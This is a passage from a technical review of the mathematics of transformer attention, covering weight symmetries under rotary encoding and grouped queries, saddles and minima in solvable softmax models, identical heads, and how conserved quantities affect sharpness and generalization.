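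Tran and colleagues prove that a layer with rotary encoding generically has no symmetries beyond these and the reordering of heads, and Wang and Wang find the same group. Tran and colleagues first treat a more general layer, in which each head has a separate attention matrix for every distance, and show that the heads are independent. This determines the products KᵀRₙQ for all nonzero distances n, and the rest of the proof needs only distances one and two. If K′ and Q′ give the same product as K and Q at distance one, full rank implies Q′ = DQ for some invertible D, which also fixes K′. Equality at distance two then requires D to commute with R₁.

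Rotary encoding adds 48,384 dimensions to the function space, but the new space doesn't contain the old one. To ignore positions, a rotary head would need KᵀR₁Q = KᵀQ, which is impossible when K and Q have rank a. This contradicts the conclusion Tran and colleagues reach in their 2026 paper, that rotary encoding makes the class of functions strictly larger. They also conclude that the larger class helps explain rotary encoding's popularity, but a gain of about 2% in dimension is a weak explanation for a design choice that changes how attention handles distance. Morrow treats the gain as a side effect.

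The remaining freedom still affects measurements. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that, even with rotary encoding, multiplying a head's queries by a number c and dividing its keys by c leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling divides the gradient for the query matrix by c and multiplies the gradient for the key matrix by c, so it can change a ranking of heads by gradient size.

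### Grouped queries and biases

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, which saves memory when a model generates text. Heads in the same group must then use the same C and the same D. If C differed between two heads, they could no longer share a key matrix. The theorem for ordinary layers implies that no other continuous symmetries appear, since a grouped layer is an ordinary layer with repeated matrices. Swapping heads within a group or swapping whole groups also leaves the layer's function unchanged.

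For layers of width 768 with 12 heads of size 64, grouping and rotary encoding have the following effects:

| Layer | Weights | Flat directions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,359,296 | 98,304 | 4.2% |
| Rotary encoding | 2,359,296 | 49,920 | 2.1% |
| Four groups of three heads | 1,572,864 | 32,768 | 2.1% |
| Both | 1,572,864 | 16,640 | 1.1% |

In larger models, the share is smaller still. Morrow gives the example of Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta with 64 heads of size 128 in eight groups. Grouping reduces the flat directions from queries and keys from 1,048,576 to 131,072 per layer, and rotary encoding reduces them further to 1,024. The total, including the 131,072 from values and outputs, is less than 0.1% of the layer's 151 million attention weights.

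GPT-2 also adds a bias, a constant vector, to its queries, keys and values. Morrow shows that the key and value biases are redundant. A key bias shifts all the scores of a given token by the same amount, which softmax cancels. A value bias adds the same vector to every output, because the attention weights sum to one, so the layer's output bias can absorb it. Together, the two biases add another 1,536 redundant numbers per layer. With rotary encoding, however, a key bias has an effect, because the rotation makes its contribution to the score depend on the distance between the tokens.

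### Skip connections, normalization and the shared rotation

A full transformer also learns the embedding, which turns each word piece into a vector, and the output matrix, which turns the final vectors into predictions. Learning these two matrices restores some of the freedom that skip connections remove. In a network without normalization, we can multiply all embeddings by an invertible matrix C, change each layer's weights so that they undo C on the layer's input and apply C to its output, and undo C in the final output matrix. The predictions stay the same. This gives 768² = 589,824 flat directions for the whole network, whereas the network without skip connections had that many between each pair of adjacent layers.

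Normalization restricts C further. RMS normalization divides each token by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. In GPT-2 and most later models, each layer normalizes its input tokens but leaves the residual stream, the sum carried forward by the skip connections, unnormalized. If C rotates or reflects the tokens, their lengths don't change, so the normalized tokens rotate or reflect in the same way and the next matrices can compensate, whatever the gains are. A general C would scale different tokens' lengths by different factors, and the next matrices couldn't compensate for that. This leaves one rotation or reflection of the entire residual stream, with 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 free parameters. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* identified this symmetry.

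GPT-2 uses layer normalization, which also subtracts the mean of the entries. Tran and colleagues note that the full set of rotations then works only after a change of parametrization. Rotations that leave the direction (1, ..., 1) fixed work without this change, but they have 293,761 parameters instead of 294,528.

GPT-2 presents another obstacle because it uses the same matrix for the embedding and the final output. This matrix would have to rotate in the same way at both ends, with the gains of the final normalization in between. If these gains are all different, almost no rotation works, and the continuous freedom disappears.

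Normalization also creates redundancy. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of the next matrices leaves the output unchanged, which gives 768 flat directions per normalization. Layer normalization also removes the mean of a token's entries from each layer's input. A layer can therefore add the same number to all entries of a token without effect, and each row of the query, key and value matrices has one direction that never affects the result. For an attention layer of GPT-2 size, the gains and the matrix rows together add 768 + 3 × 768 = 3,072 flat directions to the 98,304.

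The feed-forward layers also have symmetries. Their hidden neurons can be permuted and, in some designs, rescaled without changing the network's function. *Same Function, Different Gradients* describes the rescaling in Llama models, where each feed-forward neuron contributes one flat direction. Tran and colleagues (2024) list a symmetry group for a block with attention, normalization and a feed-forward layer, but claim only that these transformations preserve the function. Their list includes permutations of the neurons but not rescaling, which is also a symmetry because the block uses ReLU.

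### Several heads in several layers

The theorems for one layer don't establish how far a deep network's function determines its weights, and Konda's proof for deep networks covers only one head per layer. In January 2026, Shahverdi and colleagues called the question open for a model with several heads per layer.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (September 2026) covers networks with several heads and several layers. Its result for the final outputs is that if a network has q weights, its outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs of a given length determine its outputs on all inputs of that length. For 12 attention layers of GPT-2 size, this means 56,623,105 inputs. Two networks that agree on all of them compute the same function, but the theorem does not show how their weights can differ.

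A second theorem in the same paper has a stronger conclusion but assumes that we can observe the output of every layer. In that case, d(2H + 1) + 1 suitably chosen inputs determine the function from the input to each layer's output for almost all weights. At GPT-2 size, this is 19,201 inputs of at most 65 tokens. By the theorem for one layer, the weights of each layer are then generically determined up to the symmetries within that layer. Observing the intermediate tokens fixes the coordinates between layers, so this result doesn't answer the question that Shahverdi and colleagues raised.

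Konda's method suggests a way to answer it for generic weights. With several heads, the ε² term in the average output for the tokens m + εz and m − εz becomes

Σₕ (zᵀAₕm) Bₕz,

which in general can't be split into the contributions of individual heads. The ε⁴ term contains the cubes (zᵀAₕm)³, and for generic heads these do allow such a split. The second layer contributes only from ε⁶ onwards, so it doesn't interfere. A proof would have to carry this through all the layers and handle the changes of coordinates between them.

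The sources disagree about what is known for complete transformers. Wang and Wang state that the symmetry group of the full model is the product of the groups of its layers. Taken literally, this can't be right for models with RMS normalization and separate embedding and output matrices. The shared rotation leaves such a model's function unchanged but acts on all layers at once, so it doesn't belong to the product. The formula is better read as describing the symmetries within attention heads, which is how Wang and Wang describe their result in the companion paper. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, no work had fully characterized the symmetries across the layers of deep models. The number of flat directions counted for a whole transformer is therefore a lower bound.

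## Softmax attention on tasks that can be solved exactly: minima, saddles and identical heads

The symmetries of a softmax transformer determine which weights are equivalent, but they do not locate its minima and saddles. The counting method for the smallest lightning head does not work with softmax, so researchers have chosen tasks where the inputs are long enough, the data plentiful enough or the token dimension high enough for random fluctuations to average out. The loss then depends on only a few numbers, and researchers can analyze its critical points directly.

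### Classification from an infinitely long prompt

In *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026) study a single head that classifies an input by comparing it with labelled examples. Each example is a token that combines an input x with a label y of +1 or −1. The inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with mean m₊ or m₋ and a shared covariance matrix Γ. For the query, an input x without a label, the head outputs a number f(x) whose sign is the predicted label. Training lowers the average of log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), where y is the query's true label.

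As the prompt grows, the weighted sum over tokens approaches an average over the whole distribution. For a single Gaussian class, the exponential weights of softmax only shift the mean, so the output is a linear function of the query plus a constant. With two classes, the query also determines how the total weight divides between them, which adds a sigmoid:

f(x) = w·x + b + r σ(s₀ + s·x).

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and s₀ is the logarithm of the ratio of the class frequencies. Four groups of weights determine the coefficients. U compares the tokens' inputs with the query, u compares their labels with the query, v copies inputs to the prediction and c copies labels:

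w = UΓv, b = v·m₋ − c, r = v·(m₊ − m₋) + 2c, s = 2u + U(m₊ − m₋).

The best possible predictor for this task is linear, f*(x) = w*·x + b*, so the head does not need the sigmoid. Setting r to zero removes the sigmoid, and setting s to zero makes it constant.

Every critical point of the loss, as a function of w, b, r and s, is a global minimum. For fixed s, the prediction is linear in w, b and r, and the loss is convex in the prediction, so the loss is at its minimum for that s wherever its derivatives with respect to all three are zero. This minimum is also the global one, because w = w*, b = b* and r = 0 give the best predictor for every s.

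### How the weights add saddles

Training changes the coefficients only through the weights U, u, v and c. New critical points can appear only where small changes to the weights cannot move the coefficients in every direction. Gabet and colleagues prove that the coefficients are restricted in this way exactly when v = 0 or m₊ = −m₋. When m₊ = −m₋, every weight setting satisfies r = −2b, so b and r cannot change independently.

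For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers from two equally frequent classes, with means 2 and 0 and variance 1 within each class. The best predictor is 2x − 2. If U and v are zero, the head predicts c·tanh(ux). If u and c are zero too, it predicts 0 for every input, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, and all the slopes are zero. Changing u and c slightly from zero changes the loss by about −uc/2, which is negative if they have the same sign and positive if they have opposite signs, so the point is a saddle. It is spurious in the sense of Trager and colleagues, because raising w would lower the loss, but w is the product of U and v, which are both zero.

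All the extra critical points are of this kind. If m₊ ≠ −m₋, every critical point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, where the loss has negative curvature in at least one direction. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier proofs that gradient methods escape strict saddles, although they can slow down exponentially near them.

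### Why training might still not converge

A list of critical points does not rule out that the weights grow forever. In the example, take v = −2, U = −½, c = 2 + R/2 and u = ½ + 2/R for a large number R. The prediction is then

f(x) = x − 2 − R/2 + R σ(4x/R).

The last term is close to R/2 + x, so f(x) is close to the best predictor. At x = 1, where the best prediction is 0, f is off by about 0.013 for R = 10 and 0.00013 for R = 100. The loss approaches its minimum while c grows without bound. Gabet and colleagues construct such sequences in general. The theorem about critical points does not rule out that training follows one, though they do not claim that it does.

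They prove convergence in only two cases. One is when m₊ ≠ −m₋ and gradient flow starts close enough to a minimum with r = 0 and s ≠ 0. The only flat directions there lead to other minima, and gradient flow converges exponentially fast. At minima with s = 0 and r ≠ 0, a small change in s has the same first-order effect on the prediction as a change in w, so the two can cancel. This adds as many directions of zero curvature as the input has entries, and convergence was markedly slower in their experiment. Both kinds of minimum compute the same function, so equivalent weights can differ in how fast training approaches them.

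In the second case, the classes are equally frequent and m₊ = −m₋. Gradient flow then converges to a best predictor from any start with U = 0, u = 0, c = 0 and a nonzero v orthogonal to the vectors m₊, Γm₊, Γ²m₊ and so on. Choosing a v that meets this condition exactly requires knowing the means and the covariance, but a random v in a high-dimensional space nearly meets it if the vectors span only a few dimensions. In experiments with 20 dimensions, training quickly came close to the best loss without knowledge of the means or the covariance.

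The theorem also assumes that the product of the key and query matrices is trained directly. Training K and Q separately adds more critical points, as it does in a lightning head. In the example, the setting with c = 1 and all other weights zero is not critical, because the slope with respect to u is −½. It becomes critical if U and u come from a product KᵀQ with K = Q = 0. The landscape theorem covers only this classification task, which linear attention could also solve. For removing noise from data with several clusters, Gabet and colleagues prove that two softmax heads can represent the best solution exactly, while linear attention cannot closely approximate it with any number of heads.

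### Attending by position or by content

Softmax attention can also have two competing minima, one with attention based on token position and the other with attention based on token content. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) gave an early exact example. Each input sequence consists of two random tokens, x₁ and x₂, and the target output combines two mixtures of them. The first mixture uses softmax attention with a hidden vector q*, so its weights depend on the tokens' content. The second uses fixed weights, 0.6 for the token itself and 0.4 for the other token. A number ω between 0 and 1 sets the second mixture's share of the target.

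The model that learns this task has a single trainable vector q, which it uses for both queries and keys. It adds a position vector p to the first token and −p to the second. Each token then has one number, h₁ = q·(x₁ + p) for the first and h₂ = q·(x₂ − p) for the second, and the score between two tokens is the product of their numbers, up to a constant.

In the positional solution, q overlaps with p but not with q*. Apart from random variation, h₁ equals some number t and h₂ equals −t, whatever the tokens contain. Each token has score t² with itself and −t² with the other, so it attends mostly to itself, with weights 0.6 and 0.4 when t = 0.45. In the semantic solution, q overlaps with q* but not with p, so the scores depend on the tokens' content.

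Each solution has an equivalent copy, because q and −q give the same scores. With separate keys and queries, any invertible C would give equivalent weights, but using one vector for both leaves only this change of sign. The positional and semantic solutions are different functions, and the amount of data determines which has the lower training loss. Cui and colleagues let the number of training sequences n and the token width d grow together. For a wide range of ω, there is a critical ratio n/d at which the two solutions have the same loss. The global minimum is the positional solution below this ratio and the semantic solution above it. The critical ratio rises with ω, because the dependence on content is harder to detect when it makes up less of the target.

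The attention head also needed more data before it outperformed a simpler model. Cui and colleagues compared it with a linear model that mixes the two tokens by position alone. In the example they examined most closely, with ω = 0.3, the linear model had the lower test error wherever the head's best solution was positional. In all the settings they tried, the head overtook the linear model only at or above the ratio where the semantic solution became the global minimum.

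The calculation describes the landscape, not the path of training. In experiments with d = 1,000, Cui and colleagues reached the two minima by starting gradient descent at p or at q*, and starting at q* requires knowing the answer. From random starts, training could reach either minimum or get stuck at a different one. The derivation also assumes without proof that a certain iterative algorithm converges.

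### The abrupt appearance of copying

A similar competition arises when a head learns to copy the previous token. Copying is the first step of an induction head, a circuit that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one attention layer that receives L random tokens from a vocabulary of size V and has to output the previous token at each position.

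They group all weight settings that produce the same attention pattern. Each pattern then has an effective loss, which is lower when the pattern fits the data better and when more settings with small weights produce it. Because of the task's symmetry, two numbers are enough to describe the relevant patterns: the strength of uniform attention to all tokens and the strength of attention to the previous token.

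With softmax, the effective loss has two minima, one near uniform attention and one near copying. The copying minimum gets deeper as the number of training sequences grows, and at about 300 sequences in the main example it becomes the lower of the two. The best attention pattern then jumps from near-uniform to near-copying and the loss drops suddenly, which physicists call a first-order phase transition.

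There is a gap between the minima because a small preference for the right token gives it only a small share of the attention. With 25 tokens, a token whose score exceeds all others by 1 receives only about 10% of the attention, and it needs a lead of about 3.2 to receive half. The required lead grows like ln L, and what it takes to produce it grows with the square of the lead. This explains the factor ln²L in the theory's estimate that the number of sequences needed for the transition is proportional to L ln²L.

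With very little data, the best pattern for linear attention is zero, which softmax cannot produce because its weights always sum to one. In theory, uniform attention starts to grow continuously from zero at about 23 sequences, and copying later replaces it gradually. Lavie and colleagues attribute the first change to a symmetry of the effective loss, which stays the same if the whole attention pattern changes sign. This is the rescaling symmetry of a lightning head with λ = −1, since the output matrix can absorb the sign. Softmax removes this symmetry, so the two kinds of attention differ in which weights are equivalent as well as in the kind of transition.

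The number of sequences that linear attention needs for copying grows like L^(3/2)V^(1/2), which is faster than the L ln²L of softmax attention for long sequences. The advantage of softmax is hard to see at moderate lengths, because both leading terms grow by a factor of about eight from 25 to 100 tokens.

Networks trained with Adam, a standard optimizer, closely matched the theory. All softmax runs found the global minimum, but some linear attention runs did not, and Lavie and colleagues left these out of the comparison. They conclude that copying appears without warning. However, the theory concerns increasing amounts of data and treats each amount separately, so it does not by itself show that copying must appear suddenly during a single training run. It also covers only one head in one layer, with independent random tokens and a very wide model.

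Evidence from trained language models is mixed on whether sudden improvements come from a few heads or many. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces sudden gains on individual tasks to a few heads. On a task that requires repeating a sequence, two of these heads changed from roughly uniform attention, one to a previous-token pattern and the other to a copying pattern, and the model needed both. Patching only the selected heads recovered the performance gap between the models before and after the jump. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cites controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behavior and their combined effect produced the sharp change. A sudden drop in the loss is therefore weak evidence that any single head jumped between minima.

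### Several heads looking for one token

With several heads, the main question becomes how they come to do different things. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, study a task in which one token, at a random position in the sequence, carries a signal and the others are pure noise. The model has to output the token with the signal. The signal is a combination of a few fixed directions, with coefficients that vary from sequence to sequence.

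Each head h has one trainable vector kₕ. The head gives each token x the score kₕ·x, applies softmax to the scores and outputs the weighted sum of the tokens. The model has no value or output matrices, and its prediction is the average of the heads' outputs. When the token width D is very large, the loss depends only on how well each head's vector aligns with each signal direction and on the sizes and overlaps of the parts of these vectors outside the signal directions. Sagitova and colleagues derive closed equations for how these quantities change during training.

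In their simplest example, the signal has two directions of equal strength. The coefficient of the first is constant, and that of the second is positive or negative at random. Training has two phases:

- First, all heads align with the constant direction. This takes a time that does not depend on D, about 1 in their units.
- Then the heads split along the second direction. This takes a time proportional to log D, about 10 for two heads and D = 10,000.

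A head that favors the positive version of the second direction does worse when the sign is negative. Moving all heads the same way therefore has no first-order benefit, but heads that move in opposite ways can cover both cases. For two heads with alignments a₁ and a₂ to this direction, the loss near the saddle is approximately

constant + P(a₁ + a₂)² − N(a₁² + a₂²),

where P and N are positive. If a₁ = −a₂, the first term vanishes and the loss falls. The number N is proportional to the variance of the signal's coefficient, so the heads split first along the direction that varies most. For example, if two directions have variances 8 and 2, differences between heads initially grow four times as fast along the first.

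The logarithm comes from the random start, where the heads' alignments differ by about 1/√D. Near the saddle this difference grows exponentially, so the time it needs to reach a visible size is proportional to log √D. Going from D = 10,000 to D = 100 million would only double this time. Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that, relative to this time, the split becomes perfectly sharp as D grows. They support this with a heuristic argument and simulations.

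With more signal directions, training moves from one saddle to the next, and the heads separate along one direction at a time. The analysis is rigorous for the beginning of the first split and relies on heuristic arguments and numerical solutions for the later stages. At the end of training, a head usually responds to a mixture of directions. With two directions and four heads, for example, each head takes one of the four combinations of signs.

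Ordinary softmax makes every head contribute, even when nothing in the sequence matches it, which adds noise. Sagitova and colleagues therefore propose a normalization that divides by the total over all heads, so that a head without a match contributes little. With this normalization, heads tend to learn single directions. They found the same difference with handwritten digits, where softmax heads mixed several digits and the new normalization produced heads with recognizable individual digits. The model has only one layer and no skip connections, so these results do not show which pattern a full transformer would learn.

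Whether training passes close to saddles depends on the optimizer as well as the landscape. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines linear attention with several heads on a regression task. Starting from small initial weights, gradient flow moves from saddle to saddle and learns one head at a time. An idealized version of Muon, an optimizer that makes steps of equal size along all the main directions of a weight matrix, learns all heads at the same rate and does not pass through the saddles.

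### Why identical heads stay identical

Two heads with exactly the same weights cannot become different during training. Swapping two heads does not change the loss, so the gradient for the first head at weights (h₁, h₂) equals the gradient for the second head at (h₂, h₁). If h₁ = h₂, both heads have the same gradient, receive the same update and remain identical. Random batches do not separate them, because both heads' gradients are computed on the same batch.

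Şimşek and colleagues prove this for any model with interchangeable units. They also prove the converse, that units that start unequal cannot become equal in finite time under gradient flow, although the flow can approach a point where they are equal as time goes to infinity. Gradient flow therefore cannot cross the set of weights with two identical units, but it can follow that set closely for a long time.

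Their illustration has two units with one weight each and the loss

log(1 + ½(w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + ½(w₁w₂ − 2)²).

The minima are (1, 2) and (2, 1), which differ only in the order of the weights. If training starts with w₁ = w₂, it ends with both weights at ∛3 (about 1.44), where the loss is about 0.01. This point is a minimum among settings with equal weights but a saddle in the full plane. Near it, a small difference between w₁ and w₂ grows like e^(0.079t), so making the initial difference ten times smaller delays the escape from the saddle by about 29 units of time. The same logarithmic delay appears in the model with several heads.

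Two attention heads that compute the same function have to have the same weights, or weights that differ only by orthogonal transformations within the heads, to keep computing the same function during training. If their keys and queries differ by some other invertible matrix C, the heads can still start out computing the same function, but their updates generally change the attention matrices in different ways, so the functions become different.

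Random initialization almost never produces two identical heads. In GPT-2 small, the two heads would have to agree in all 196,608 of their weights, not counting biases. Identical heads still matter because training can pass near points where two heads are identical, and because someone enlarging a trained model can create them by copying a head. The copies then need different output matrices or some other source of asymmetry before training can give them different roles.

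### From a critical point to a line of critical points

Suppose a transformer is at a critical point, and one of its heads has the matrices K, Q, V and O. We build a larger model by replacing this head with two copies that have the same K, Q and V. The first copy gets the output matrix βO and the second gets (1 − β)O, for any number β. This split, from *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, leaves the function unchanged.

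The new weights are also a critical point. The slope for K in the first copy measures how a change in its keys affects the loss. The change acts through the output matrix βO, so its effect is β times as large as in the original head. The same holds for Q and V. The slope for the output matrix depends only on what enters that matrix and on what happens after the head, and both are the same as before. This gives:

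| Matrix | Slope in the first copy | Slope in the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| K, Q and V | β × original slope | (1 − β) × original slope |
| Output matrix | original slope | original slope |

All the original slopes are zero, so the new ones are zero for every β. One critical point of the smaller model therefore becomes a line of critical points of the larger one. A penalty on squared weights generally removes this line, because the penalty's slope for K does not shrink with β.

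Şimşek and colleagues give the general argument for networks of neurons, in which a neuron's incoming weights are copied and its outgoing weights are split between the two copies. Moving one copy's share β from 1 to 0 transfers the whole output to the other copy without changing the loss, so the two units trade roles. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) contains an earlier form of the argument.

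It matters that the shares are plain numbers. Any two output matrices O₁ and O₂ with O₁ + O₂ = O also give the same function, but the slope for K in the first copy depends on O₁ alone and need not be zero. A fiber can therefore contain both critical and non-critical settings, as happened with the smallest lightning head.

Tran and colleagues proved that softmax heads are independent, which limits how a larger layer can reproduce a smaller one. If the smaller layer's heads all have different attention matrices, the larger layer needs at least one head with each of these matrices, and any remaining heads must have no combined effect.

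### Saddle or minimum?

If the original point is a strict saddle, every point on the new line is a strict saddle too, because the larger model can lower the loss in the same way. If the original point is a global minimum with zero loss, the line consists of global minima. For neurons, Şimşek and colleagues report from earlier work that a local minimum at which the smaller model still makes errors can produce both local minima and saddles.

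For attention heads, we can work out what happens by moving the copies apart. Let u be a small change to K, Q and V. Change the first copy by (1 − β)u and the second by −βu. Their first-order effects on the output cancel, and the loss changes by about

½ β(1 − β) S(u),

where S(u) is the second-order change in the original head's output along u, multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that output and averaged over the data. The output is linear in V, so S has no terms that are quadratic in V alone. It does have mixed terms that combine a change in V with a change in K or Q. If any of these is nonzero, S takes both positive and negative values, and every point on the line except possibly β = 0 and β = 1 is a strict saddle.

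If the tokens are single numbers, the mixed terms vanish, because changing V only rescales the output and the slopes for K and Q are already zero. If the tokens are vectors, the mixed terms need not vanish as long as the model makes errors. Copying a head therefore usually turns a local minimum into a line of saddles, from which the larger model can lower its loss by giving the two heads different roles.

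A critical point of a layer with 11 different heads gives 11 × 12!/2, or about 2.6 billion, separate lines of this kind in a layer with 12 heads, according to the formula of Şimşek and colleagues. That is 5.5 times the number of orderings of 12 heads, and it doesn't include changes of basis within the heads.

For networks with one hidden layer, Şimşek and colleagues compare the numbers of such saddle sets and sets of global minima. The saddle sets outnumber the sets of minima when the network is only slightly wider than the task requires, but not when it is much wider. In their experiment, they trained networks on data generated by a network with four hidden neurons. Networks with five hidden neurons reached a global minimum in only some of 50 runs, while networks with 45 did so consistently. The work discussed here does not include the corresponding comparison for attention heads, and a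 count of sets does not measure how likely training is to come near them.

### A topological test for symmetric critical points

The copying argument starts from a known critical point. *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits* (Liu, 2026) gives a test that can prove a symmetric critical point exists without finding it. For a function of one variable, if the slope is negative at the left end of an interval and positive at the right end, it must be zero somewhere in between. Liu's index extends this idea to regions of weight space with a symmetry, provided the gradient is nonzero on the region's boundary. If the index contains a certain type of symmetry, the region has a critical point with at least that symmetry.

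The test covers attention only in a toy example, a transformer with one layer, one head and 3 × 3 matrices. Liu adds a term to the loss, designed to place the critical points in a known region, and considers permutations of the three coordinates inside the head. The index then certifies critical points with two kinds of symmetry. In one kind, all three query-key coordinates have identical weights, and so do two of the three value coordinates. The other kind is the same with query-key and value coordinates swapped.

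The method requires a compact symmetry group, such as permutations or rotations, so it does not cover transforming K and Q by an arbitrary invertible matrix C. Liu leaves layers with several heads to future work. The index could in principle apply to permutations of heads, but no one has yet used it to prove anything about identical heads in a transformer.

### Saddles that do not come from identical heads

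A single head can also pass through a series of saddles during training. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a one-layer softmax transformer that learns to predict the next token of a random sequence in which one token is more frequent than the others. They analyze gradient flow starting from very small weights, for very long sequences and unlimited data.

At first, only the embedding and the output projection grow, because the gradients for K and Q vanish to leading order when all weights are small. The network approaches a saddle at K = Q = 0, where it predicts every token with its overall frequency, whatever the input. There, K and Q have a single unstable direction, along which each makes the other grow, as in the one-number lightning head. Attention then starts to favor the frequent token. Later changes in the embeddings weaken this preference, and the network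 approaches another critical point.

The rare tokens there act much like identical heads. If they all have exactly the same frequency, the network treats them alike and cannot develop separate embedding directions for them. Chen and colleagues add small differences between their frequencies, which let training leave this state and start a new cycle. Unlike the symmetry between heads, which comes from the architecture, the symmetry that holds training back here comes from the data.

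Chen and colleagues observed the same cycle of growing and weakening preference on two English text datasets, WikiText and TinyStories. This supports the sequence of stages, but it does not show that a large transformer comes close to the saddles the theory describes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise concludes that the link between head specialization and movement from saddle to saddle is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

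## Gradient descent on one query-key pair: which of the equivalent weights training reaches

Each minimum of an attention head belongs to a valley of equivalent weights. Where in the valley training ends depends on the initial weights and the optimizer, so a list of critical points isn't enough to predict it. We can see how with a single query-key pair, because the loss depends on K and Q only through the attention matrix A = KᵀQ.

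### What gradient flow keeps constant

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to A. By the chain rule, the gradients for Q and K are KG and QGᵀ, so gradient flow follows

dQ/dt = −KG and dK/dt = −QGᵀ.

The products QQᵀ and KKᵀ then change at the same rate:

d(QQᵀ)/dt = d(KKᵀ)/dt = −KGQᵀ − QGᵀKᵀ.

Their difference D = QQᵀ − KKᵀ, the imbalance, therefore keeps its initial value throughout training, whatever the data and with or without softmax.

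*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives such conservation laws from symmetries in general and compares them to Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities such as energy. If adding the same number to every weight in a group leaves the loss unchanged, gradient flow conserves the sum of those weights. If multiplying one group by a number and dividing another by it leaves the loss unchanged, gradient flow conserves the difference between the groups' sums of squares.

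A query-key pair has fewer conserved numbers than flat directions. For a head of size 64, the symmetric matrix D contains 64 × 65/2 = 2,080 independent numbers, while the invertible matrix C of the query-key symmetry has 4,096. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) explains that these counts differ because only the directions in which C stretches the queries and keys, not those in which it rotates them, give a conserved quantity. The paper also cites a proof that this kind of factorization has no further independent conservation laws.

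The rotations still constrain each step. SS derives the identity

∇_Q Qᵀ = K (∇_K)ᵀ,

where ∇_Q and ∇_K are the gradients for Q and K, and confirmed it numerically at every step of a small training run. It consists of a² equations. The symmetric part of the identity gives the conservation of D. The rest restricts the direction of each step, but how far the queries and keys have rotated by the end depends on the path.

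With rotary position encoding, only the rescaling of each pair of coordinates gives a conserved quantity, so a head of size 64 has 32 of them.

### One query weight and one key weight

Let q and k be single numbers and let the loss be ½(qk − 1)². The minima form the curve qk = 1, and gradient flow conserves h = q² − k².

If training starts at q = 2 and k = 0.1, h is 3.99. Training must then end where qk = 1 and q² − k² = 3.99, which is at q ≈ 2.056 and k ≈ 0.486. If q and k start at equal positive values, h is zero and training ends at q = k = 1, which gives the same function as the first endpoint.

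The curvature across the valley, however, is different. At a minimum, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has eigenvalue zero along the valley and

q² + k² = √(h² + 4)

across it. This is 4.46 at the first endpoint and 2 at the second.

The imbalance also affects the speed of learning. The product p = qk follows

dp/dt = (1 − p) √(h² + 4p²),

so a larger imbalance makes the same function change faster. For example, the starting points (2, 0.1) and (0.447, 0.447) both have p = 0.2. Gradient flow brings p to 0.99 after 1.01 units of time from the first, but needs 2.99 units from the second.

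Gradient flow also cannot end at the saddle q = k = 0 if h is nonzero at the start, because h is zero there. From q = 1 and k = −1, h is zero and gradient flow converges to the saddle. At the low-rank saddles of larger heads, K and Q have a zero row in common. D then has a zero row too, so gradient flow cannot end at such a saddle if D is invertible at the start. It can still pass close to one if the initial weights are small, because D is then also small.

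### Why sharpness can mislead

Sharpness measures how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Many researchers have used it to predict generalization, expecting networks at flat minima to do better on new data. But sharpness also depends on which of the equivalent weights a network has. At q = 10 and k = 0.1, the curvature is about 100, although the function is the same as at q = k = 1.

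Attention layers with softmax behave similarly. In *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2025) calculated the exact Hessian of one such layer with squared error. The block for the query weights contains the key weights as a factor twice. Doubling the key weights and halving the query weights therefore multiplies the query block by four and divides the key block by four, without changing the layer's function.

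Adaptive sharpness, a common correction, measures each weight's change relative to the weight's size. This works for the one-number pair because changing q or k by 1% changes the product by 1% at every point of the fiber. It does not work for a matrix C that mixes different rows of K and Q. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested adaptive sharpness mostly on transformers and found that it did not correlate well with generalization, but correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate.

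Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, suspected that the uncorrected symmetries of attention were responsible. Their geodesic sharpness considers only changes that lead out of the fiber and measures them in a way that does not depend on C. For example, one version measures a change to Q relative to QQᵀ. The changes follow geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in this geometry. For attention, da Silva and colleagues approximate these geodesics to second order.

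The table gives rank correlations between sharpness and the generalization gap, which is the difference between test and training performance. A rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The two geodesic values come from two ways of measuring distance.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 small linear networks on synthetic data | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
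| 72 versions of the image model CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

Accounting for the symmetries made the correlation between sharpness and generalization stronger in all three cases, but its sign varied. Flatter models generalized better in the BERT experiments, while sharper models did in the CLIP experiments. Da Silva and colleagues have no explanation for this and acknowledge that it limits the measure's use for prediction. The experiments support the claim that symmetries had hidden a relationship between sharpness and generalization, but not the general rule that flat minima generalize better.

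*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical link between stable training and generalization for networks that fit their training data exactly. It defines flatness and a linearized version of training on the space that remains after removing the symmetries. If training is stable there, the solution must be flat, which implies that the function is smooth and generalizes.

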